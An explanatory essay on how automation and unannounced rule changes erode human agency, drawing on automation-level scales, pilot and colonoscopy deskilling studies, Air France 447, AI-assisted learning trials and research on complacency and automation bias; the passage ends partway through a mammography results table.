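# How automated decisions and unannounced rule changes reduce human agency

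## What agency is and how automation can reduce it

Human agency is the ability to make choices that reflect one's own aims and that affect what happens. People lose some of this ability when machines take over their decisions, and they can also lose it when the organisations they depend on change the rules without telling them. Researchers have mostly studied these two kinds of loss separately. Engineers and psychologists observed pilots, doctors and plant operators working with automation, while lawyers, scholars of public administration and psychologists interested in stress studied people who cannot predict how those in charge will treat them.

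Philosophers usually begin with a less demanding definition, on which a being has agency if it can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* associates this standard conception above all with Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Harry Frankfurt added in 1971 that persons, unlike other agents, care about which of their own desires move them. The phrase "one's own aims" allows for this. Research on technology puts more weight on results. For example, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of conversations between people and chatbots, includes influence over outcomes in its definition of human agency. By that definition, someone can make carefully reasoned choices and still have little agency if those choices change nothing.

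### Capacity, authority and the feeling of control

"Being in control" can mean having three different things, each of which people can lose separately. Capacity is the skill and knowledge to make a decision well. Authority is the power to make a decision that takes effect because that person made it. The sense of agency is the feeling of being the cause of an action and its outcome. Full agency requires both capacity and authority, but the feeling of agency may be wrong.

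A caseworker in a benefits office interviews claimants, reads their payslips, works out what the rules entitle them to and signs the award. If the office automates these tasks one by one, what the caseworker loses depends on which tasks are automated and on what terms.

Automation can reduce a caseworker's authority, capacity or feeling of being in charge while leaving the other two intact. If new software calculates every award and the office forbids staff to change the figure, the caseworker loses authority. They still know the rules and could calculate the award by hand, and they may still feel in charge because they ask the questions, enter the answers and send the letter. If the software only recommends awards and staff may overrule it, the caseworker can lose capacity instead. After five years of accepting good recommendations, they may be unable to work out a difficult claim unaided,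 yet they keep full power to decide and feel fully in charge because they sign every award. A caseworker who checks each draft by hand and corrects the bad ones keeps both authority and capacity, but may still come to feel that the machine makes the awards, because the screen fills itself in and most drafts need no change.

Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, separates the feeling of agency from the facts of who did what because people sometimes feel that they did something they did not do, and sometimes do something without feeling responsible for the outcome. A caseworker makes the first error if she feels that she decided an award that was already fixed, and the second if she corrects drafts but feels like a bystander. Researchers therefore measure the feeling separately. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), which deals with creative work, measures it on the ground that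 nobody can calculate felt agency from how the work is divided between user and AI.

People can feel in control of a decision without anyone noticing that they have lost some authority over it. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who wrote one of the expert essays in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, expected that by 2035 the most common situation would be people choosing freely among options that a system had already narrowed. Some options would be missing because they seemed obviously wrong, others because they are hard to code. Cascio thought the harm could be minor as long as people can still do something the system doesn't offer. This is only a forecast, but the mechanism is easy to picture in the benefits office, where a caseworker choosing among the awards on a screen has no reason to think of the one that the software left out.

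### Levels and stages of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system doing independently what a human used to do. That covers everything from a pocket calculator to an autopilot, so engineers grade it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed the best-known scale while studying how operators control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles from a distance. Its ten steps, in the simpler form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later gave them, look like this when a benefits office applies them:

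| Step | What the computer does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The caseworker assesses the claim by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every award the rules could allow |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists three likely awards |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows a recommended award |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The payment goes out once the caseworker clicks "approve" |
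| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The payment goes out on Friday unless the caseworker stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The caseworker gets a notice after each payment |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The caseworker can look payments up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the case | The caseworker hears only about cases the software flags |
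| 10 | Acts without any part for the person | Nobody in the office sees the award |

The caseworker's authority changes most between steps 5 and 6. Up to step 5, no payment goes out unless the caseworker acts. From step 6 onwards, the payment goes out if the caseworker does nothing, and from step 7 the caseworker can at most correct a decision after it has taken effect.

A single ladder leaves out a lot, though, because an office can automate different parts of a job to different degrees. Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In the benefits office, these would be fetching wage records, estimating a household's yearly income from them, choosing the award and paying it. An office might fully automate the fetching and leave the choice of award at step 1. The caseworker would formally keep all their authority but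 would know each claimant only through the records the software fetched. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described an extreme case, a growing class of jobs whose holders had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Both frameworks predate AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks of many steps by browsing the web, editing files or running code. "Agent" is a technical label here and doesn't imply human-like intentions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents and includes only systems that can make consequential decisions without continuous user input. Newer scales still draw on the older ones. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*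 (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents, starts its history of autonomy levels with the undersea report and then adopts five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Those levels describe the user's role, which shrinks from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They imagine an agent helping someone research the economic impact of generative AI, with the same model and tools at each level. When the user is an operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. When the user is a collaborator, the two split the plan, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent makes the plan and asks for comments, and the user may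 have no way to take over.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is hard to place at a single step of the ten. It was at step 5 when it asked the user to approve each action. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), so that an automated check reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. This is roughly step 7, but the agent returns to step 5 after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Step 5 also meant different things in practice, since users approved 97% of requests to carry out single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

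Of the four stages, the agent does much of the acquiring, analysing and acting, since it reads the files, works through them and runs the commands. The user and the agent share the deciding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 sessions to one or the other. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). These figures rely on a model's reading of transcripts and exclude sessions that ran without a person present.

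Whether such users have lost agency depends on the definition. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of research on people who make things together with AI, defines agency as intentionally starting something and control as the operational means of carrying it out. By that definition, the users gave up a lot of control but kept most of their agency. That conclusion is incomplete, however, because the way a program works also shapes what it does, and a user who cannot follow how it works may be unable to tell whether the result serves their aim.

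### Where "deskilling" comes from

The word "deskilling" became common through the work of Harry Braverman, an American Marxist. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that managers under capitalism break skilled work into simple tasks, keep the planning for themselves and leave workers the execution. Employers can then hire people for lower wages, and workers who are easy to replace have less bargaining power. Deskilling in this sense happens to an occupation. A benefits office that replaces trained caseworkers with clerks who type figures into a form has deskilled the job, even if no caseworker has forgotten anything. Researchers still disagree about how general the process is. Economic historians find that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries some trades lost skill, while others gained it or exchanged one skill for another.

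Research on automation began applying the word "deskilling" to people rather than jobs, and it now commonly means the loss of a skill after a machine takes over the work that exercised it. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, use it this way for professionals whose competence declines as they rely on AI. They also apply it to learners who never build the skill, but that needs its own name because there is no earlier level of performance to compare with. In the Claude Code figures, Braverman's division of labour is reversed, because the user keeps most of the planning and hands over the execution.

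Losing a skill does not always mean losing agency. Buijsman and colleagues accept that programmers who can no longer write code unaided may be no worse off if they do better with an assistant than they did alone. They worry far more about people losing the ability to make decisions and to control their own values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, likewise do not consider navigators disempowered if they forget how to navigate by the stars but gain GPS.

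These examples assume that the substitute stays available and that its user can tell when it fails. Forgetting long division does a caseworker no important harm, but losing the ability to see that the software has misjudged a seasonal worker's yearly income is a serious loss. Caseworkers can make little use of their power to overrule the software if they cannot recognise when it is wrong.

### Opacity and unannounced change

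A decision is opaque when the people it affects cannot find out how the decision-maker reached it or which rule applied. Some opacity comes from the technology. Neural networks have vast numbers of parameters that typically correspond to nothing anyone could name, and Buijsman and colleagues point out that users often get only an output and an accuracy score. An AI system also usually gives no clear sign that it is working outside its competence, whereas a radiologist can see that a patient has stopped holding their breath and pause the scan. Opacity also arises when organizations withhold information. A benefits office can keep even a one-line rule to itself, and companies can omit information from their documentation. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

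An unannounced change is a change to a rule or a system's behavior that the people subject to it do not hear about in advance. It differs from opacity, because a claimant who knows every current rule can still lose money to a new one the next day, and a secret rule can stay the same for decades. Opacity does make unannounced changes harder to detect, since people cannot notice a change in a rule they never saw. Anthropic announced its switch to auto mode on 7 August 2026, a week before it took effect, and left users a way to switch back. Without the notice, someone used to approving every step would have learned of the new default only when the agent stopped asking for approval.

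Psychologists use the word contingency for the degree to which an outcome depends on what a person does. Automation can lower contingency. When software decides a claimant's award, for example, the caseworker's reading of the case no longer affects the result. An unannounced rule change may leave contingency unchanged, but the claimant no longer knows how their actions affect the outcome. If reporting income the way that worked last month now brings a penalty, the claimant has no sound basis for deciding what to do until they work out why. The feeling of control also depends partly on contingency. Haggard reports that the sense of agency typically grows with the correlation between action and outcome, though few experiments have gone beyond the simple case in which pressing a button is the only cause of a tone.

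## How skills fade, or never form, when a machine does the work

People keep most skills only by using them, so a machine that takes over a task can erode the skills of the people who must step in when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about the operators of industrial plants, gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

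She argues that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of the plant as possible and leaves operators the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Usually these are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Both are hard, because attention lapses when little happens and taking over requires skills that the operator no longer exercises.

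Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of when and how far to move a control. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Someone who has monitored a plant for years may handle it like a beginner, and may struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last adjustment. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could make up for this, because operators come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens.

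Meanwhile the work gets harder, because operators take over when something is already wrong and the usual actions may not help. They then need to be more skilled and less busy than average. Bainbridge concluded that the first automated plants might run well only because former manual operators were monitoring them, and that later operators would lack their skills. She also concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would almost never get to practise on the job.

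Bainbridge knew of one plant where the night operators resisted by turning off the automatic control whenever no manager was around. She supports her argument with examples, but does not establish how quickly different skills decay.

### Which skills pilots lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested for skill decay by putting 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and removing the automation piece by piece. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the route, and a flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer.

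Pilots could still steer well by hand. During arrival and approach, they did not stray from their assigned course, speed or altitude significantly more often without the autopilot than with it. Recent practice made no detectable difference, although only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised with all the aids off. Speed control was worse when pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, and oddly it worsened more with the flight director on than off.

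The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacons on the ground, but none still practised it. Without the flight management computer, nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it. But four never set the final course printed on their chart, and seven misjudged the point to abandon the landing. Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without a significant error.

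The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the warnings that would normally identify them. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. Five never compared it with the cockpit's other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

This fits an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. By analogy, a caseworker in the benefits office would still type quickly and find the right form long after she had stopped noticing that a seasonal worker's estimated income made no sense.

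Nobody had tested the 16 pilots before they started using automation, so the simulator results cannot show how much skill each one lost. Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots who more often thought about something other than the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that whether pilots keep their skills depends on whether they follow along while the computer navigates. That is plausible, but people who are easily distracted might navigate badly in any aircraft.

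### The loss of Air France 447

In another simulated fault, every airspeed reading in the cockpit became wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the aircraft warned of a stall, which happens when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Fourteen then correctly lowered the nose, and all but one worked out what had happened, though half of them needed four or more warnings to do so.

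A real crew had faced a similar fault on 1 June 2009, when an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. French investigators concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Human, technical errors caused Rio-Paris crash*. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

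The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and began to stall within about a minute. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. They had noticed that the speed readings were unreliable but never called for the procedure that covers this. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and didn't identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the disconnection.

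Much of the investigators' account of this crash fits what medical writers call never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill, although people often cite the crash as a case of deskilling. The co-pilots had never trained in flight to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude, and knew each time that the stall was coming. Everyday work did not give them the missing practice, because autopilots normally fly the cruise.

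Poor cockpit design contributed too. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell very low, even though the plane was still stalled. The flight director kept disappearing and reappearing, and its guidance may have encouraged the co-pilot to hold the nose up. The screens did not clearly show that the speed readings disagreed. The crash is an example of Bainbridge's rare, hard case, but because of these design faults, it cannot show how much difference more practice would have made.

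### Two colonoscopy studies that seem to disagree

Colonoscopy allows a more direct test, because doctors perform the same examination many times, with and without AI. The doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected polyps on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

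*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. The adenoma detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

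Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Among the seven who were relatively inexperienced, the share of examinations that found a sizeable polyp rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it. After AI was removed, the share was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from the initial rate after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced endoscopists' rate barely changed across the three phases.

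| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Comparison of records from before and after AI arrived | Prospective trial in three fixed phases |
| Endoscopists | 19, all very experienced | 7 less experienced, 6 experienced |
| Examinations | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, of which 1,739 with AI |
| Timing of the later unaided examinations | On days without AI, while doctors used it on other days | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
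| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, sized by eye |
| Unaided detection, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3%; experienced: 28.3% and 27.2% |

Timing is one possible reason for the different results. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling might disappear after the AI is gone. They point to an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists moved their eyes over shorter distances with AI help. Someone who is used to waiting for a marker on the screen might search less thoroughly the next day, and recover the old habit a few weeks later.

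Ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the Polish figures, because the doctors had decades of experience and still did almost half of their work without AI. After the first 100 examinations at each centre, which Budzyń and colleagues left out, they performed 734 examinations with AI and 648 without it. The comparison also covered only about three months. A change in how the doctors searched, or some other change at the clinics, seems more likely.

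The choice of measure could also matter. In a randomized trial reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), the extra adenomas that doctors found with AI were mostly small. If doctors who get used to AI mainly start missing small polyps, the Norwegian measure would miss much of the loss, because it excluded everything under 5 mm. The Polish data are compatible with this, since the average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). But these growths are rare, so the study could easily have missed a real change.

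Chance may also explain some of the difference between the studies. Budzyń and colleagues estimated that, after adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% (95% confidence interval, 11% to 47%). For the experienced Norwegians, the estimated fall was 7%, with an interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but a modest loss would fit both studies. Three of the less experienced Norwegians performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. Their group was also still learning during the trial, which lasted years, and this could have hidden some deskilling.

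Neither study had a comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. In Poland, the patients after the change were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. The decline remained after adjustment for age and sex, but other differences could have contributed to it. Critics of the Polish study included van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), who responded in a letter on *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed proper trials.

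A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed endoscopists for three years and found no decline in their unaided detection. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, calls this finding a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. The Polish result is a good reason to measure unaided performance, but so far it is weak evidence that AI makes experienced doctors permanently lose a skill.

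### An accounting firm without its software

Researchers could count what the endoscopists found without AI because they still did some work without it, but an office that uses software for every case has no unaided work to measure. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm in that position. For years it had relied on software to account for fixed assets, such as machines and buildings, whose recorded value accountants reduce over time. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants discovered that they had lost much of the knowledge needed to do the work themselves.

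Neither the accountants nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how, as people came to rely on the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked the results less carefully. As their skills weakened, they relied on it more, which is one reason such arrangements are hard to reverse. This case study of one firm shows how a loss of capacity can stay hidden as long as the work keeps coming out right, but not how common this is.

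### People who learn with AI

Learners have no old skill to fall back on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learners in a randomized trial at Anthropic. They asked 52 software engineers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

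The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives a slightly smaller difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. This gap is worrying because finding errors is much of the work of checking AI-written code.

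The average hides large differences between users. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the engineers in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How the engineer used AI | Engineers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
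| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Left all the coding to the AI | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a few questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the engineers without AI, and were among the faster AI users. But the groups were tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been the ones who would have learned more anyway. Anthropic does not claim that the approach caused the scores. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group remembered later. The instructions to work as fast as possible may have encouraged delegation, though many workplaces also push people to work fast.

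The assistant was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, used through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin did not test coding agents, but they expected bigger losses with them, because users of a chat assistant at least have to think about what to ask.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in a much larger experiment, with almost a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. During mathematics practice, some students used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, others used a version instructed to give hints and withhold the answer, and the rest had only their books and notes. Compared with the students who had only books and notes, practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hint-giving version. When all the students then took an exam without AI, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower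 than the books-and-notes group, and those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as that group.

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both tools were working. The students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not realize they had learned less. The engineers were more aware of the difference, and those who worked without AI reported learning more than those who used it.

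Other workers have learned from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during chats with customers. Agents with the software resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer agents gained most. During software outages, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, and the benefit was larger for those who had used it longer.

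The job may explain the difference. Support agents see many similar problems in a week, and the suggestions showed them how good agents handle each one. They still had to read each suggestion, decide whether to use it and deal with the customer's reaction. An engineer who pastes in working code can skip all of that. The measures also differ, since handling a chat quickly doesn't require the understanding tested by a quiz about errors. The outages were unexpected, but this part of the study was not a randomized experiment.

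Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training, who could do data science with AI but not once they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. People in this position never acquired, rather than lost, the skill that their work seems to demonstrate. This can mislead an employer who later asks them to check the AI's results.

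*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse after the help was gone. As in the coding trial, some of that difference may reflect who chose to ask. The paper suggests that how much people still think for themselves while using AI may matter more than whether they use it. That explanation fits the school, the coding trial and the support desk better than a general rule that AI harms learning does.

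### Does it matter if the machine is better?

It is fair to ask why people should preserve a skill if a machine does the job better and is always available.

Medicine provides good evidence for this view. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading work. In another trial, doctors who diagnosed written cases with GPT-4's help scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who had its help would have done better to defer to it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points. If that figure and the Polish decline are both right, a clinic that used AI for every patient could still have a slightly higher detection rate despite the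 deskilling.

The claim that the machine will be available is the weaker half of the argument. The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected when the crew most needed help, and the accounting firm gave up its software after its staff had come to depend on it. Whether such a loss is dangerous depends on how long people can wait. Bainbridge pointed out that if operators can shut a process down easily and cheaply, the plant can do so automatically and nobody needs the skill to rescue it. An aircraft in the air has to keep flying, so its crew does need that skill. A benefits office is somewhere in between. It can hold a difficult claim for a day while somebody reads the rules, but it cannot stop paying people for the six months it might take to retrain its caseworkers.

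Being better on average isn't enough either, because people tend to get the cases that the machine handles badly. A system could beat caseworkers on 98 claims out of 100 and still leave them the two that require the skill they have lost. Good results in trials also don't guarantee good results elsewhere. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, already in use in hospitals, that scored only 0.63 in an independent test on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists didn't find more sizeable polyps with AI than without it. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that some trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because using it had already weakened the skills of the doctors in the comparison group.

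Preserving old skills won't guarantee good supervision of a much more capable machine, though defenders of human skill usually give supervision as a further reason to keep it. Bainbridge pointed out that if an organization uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, it makes little sense to ask a person to judge whether each of the computer's decisions is right. At most, people can check whether the results are broadly acceptable. This problem has become more pressing as machines have improved. Preserving old skills is most useful where people can still recognise a mistake, and where they would have to do the work themselves if the machine stopped.

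### What helps people keep or build skills

Of the remedies researchers have tested, tools that withhold answers have the best evidence. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that gave hints prevented the harm that the ordinary chatbot caused. It greatly improved practice scores, but exam results were no better than with books and notes. AI companies now offer similar tools. Anthropic mentions a learning mode in Claude Code and a study mode in ChatGPT, though its coding trial tested neither.

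Making help slightly harder to get may also work. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people asked for less help when each request cost them more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* also recommends tools that encourage a first attempt, delay their help or give only part of a solution. These ideas are reasonable, but the experiment did not compare such designs.

For people who already have a skill, the obvious remedy is regular practice without the machine. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that was impractical. Casner and colleagues recommended more frequent practice for pilots, especially in diagnosing faults and navigating. Pilots could practice these skills on fairly simple computer-based simulators. Hand-flying needs less practice if pilots learned it well.

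What people practise seems to matter as much as how often. In the simulator study, pilots who said their airline training included puzzling instrument readings did no better with the faults than those who said it did not. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers only a few familiar failures. The investigators of Air France 447 similarly criticised simulator sessions in which crews more or less know what is coming. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies for solving problems.

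Doctors have started to discuss the same remedy. In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods of "AI-off practice" and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without AI. They also note that doctors who spend less effort on spotting polyps may use it well elsewhere, such as in examining more of the bowel wall, so a lower unaided score is not always a loss overall. No trial has tested AI-off practice in colonoscopy. Doctors at the Polish centres had something close to it, though unplanned, because they worked without AI on many days, and their unaided detection still fell. Working without AI may help little if doctors search the same way they do when it is on.

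With separate records, the accounting firm would at least have noticed its loss. But records and practice periods are useful only if people actually work unaided, which is hard to enforce. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the participants who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers solved the problem by moving to a platform where they could record participants' screens. The Polish clinics used a simpler method, with a system that switched off automatically on days without AI.

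## Why people who monitor automation miss its failures

Keeping a skill does not help people who fail to notice that they need it. A caseworker who can calculate any award by hand will still pay a wrong one if she does not check it, or if she checks it but believes the software over the payslips. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform worse when they must take over from automation they were only monitoring. This is partly because their skills have faded, as Bainbridge argued, and partly because they do not know what is going on when the automation fails.

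### From doing the work to watching it

Someone who does a job by hand learns about the case while doing it. A caseworker choosing an award has to read the payslips, so she finds out that the claimant works only in summer. If software chooses the award, she can approve it without learning this. Researchers call such knowledge situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People who only monitor tend to lose it because they pay less attention, take in information without having to use it, and may get less feedback from the machine than they got from doing the work.

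In a 1995 experiment, an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) automated a navigation task and then failed. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

Other duties also draw attention away from the machine. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The participants had to catch whatever the routine missed. The share of malfunctions it caught stayed constant for some participants, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were missing far more of its failures than those whose routine had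 changing reliability.

When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very well, and the automation's pattern of reliability made no difference. So they could see the failures but looked for them less when they had other tasks. Sessions lasted only half an hour, so the experiment cannot show how well people would monitor a quiet control room through a night shift.

Drivers face a similar choice about where to direct their attention. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings, with some studies reporting that drivers look away from the road much more when partial automation is on. Much depends on what drivers do with the freed attention. Those who take up other tasks know less about the traffic around them than they would if they were driving manually.

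### More automation, harder failures

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more of a task or reached a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action rather than analysing information. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, on which 1 means that results always improved with more automation and −1 means they always got worse. The average was 0.51 for performance while the automation worked, and −0.34 after it failed and people had to do the task by hand. Engineers compare this pattern to taller trees falling farther, and call it the lumberjack effect.

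Situation awareness also tended to decline, with an average correlation of −0.29. But of the 11 experiments that measured it, five showed a possible loss, four showed no effect and two showed a gain.

The decline in performance after a breakdown was steepest where automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action, with a correlation of −0.90. In the benefits office, this is the difference between software that estimates a household's yearly income and software that also picks the award. The pattern is plausible, since a caseworker who has to pick the award herself must think about the claim. But the figure is uncertain, because only two of the six experiments that crossed this boundary measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both.

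The method was also coarse, because it recorded whether each difference was statistically significant but not how large it was. Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the team chose its experiments reasonably, but they doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce beforehand, so designers should draw their principles from studying those systems directly. This is a good objection to using the correlations to predict performance in a particular cockpit or office. It is a weaker objection to the more modest conclusion that an organization should include failures when it tests a new system, since trials in which everything works will favour the most automated design.

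### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when other available information shows that the advice is wrong. A caseworker who approves doubtful awards without opening the payslips is complacent. If she reads the payslips and sees that the income is seasonal, but still approves the award because she assumes the software is right, she shows automation bias. More time for checking might reduce complacency without reducing bias. Observers often struggle to tell the two apart, because someone who follows bad advice may never have looked closely at the evidence against it.

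In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

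| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

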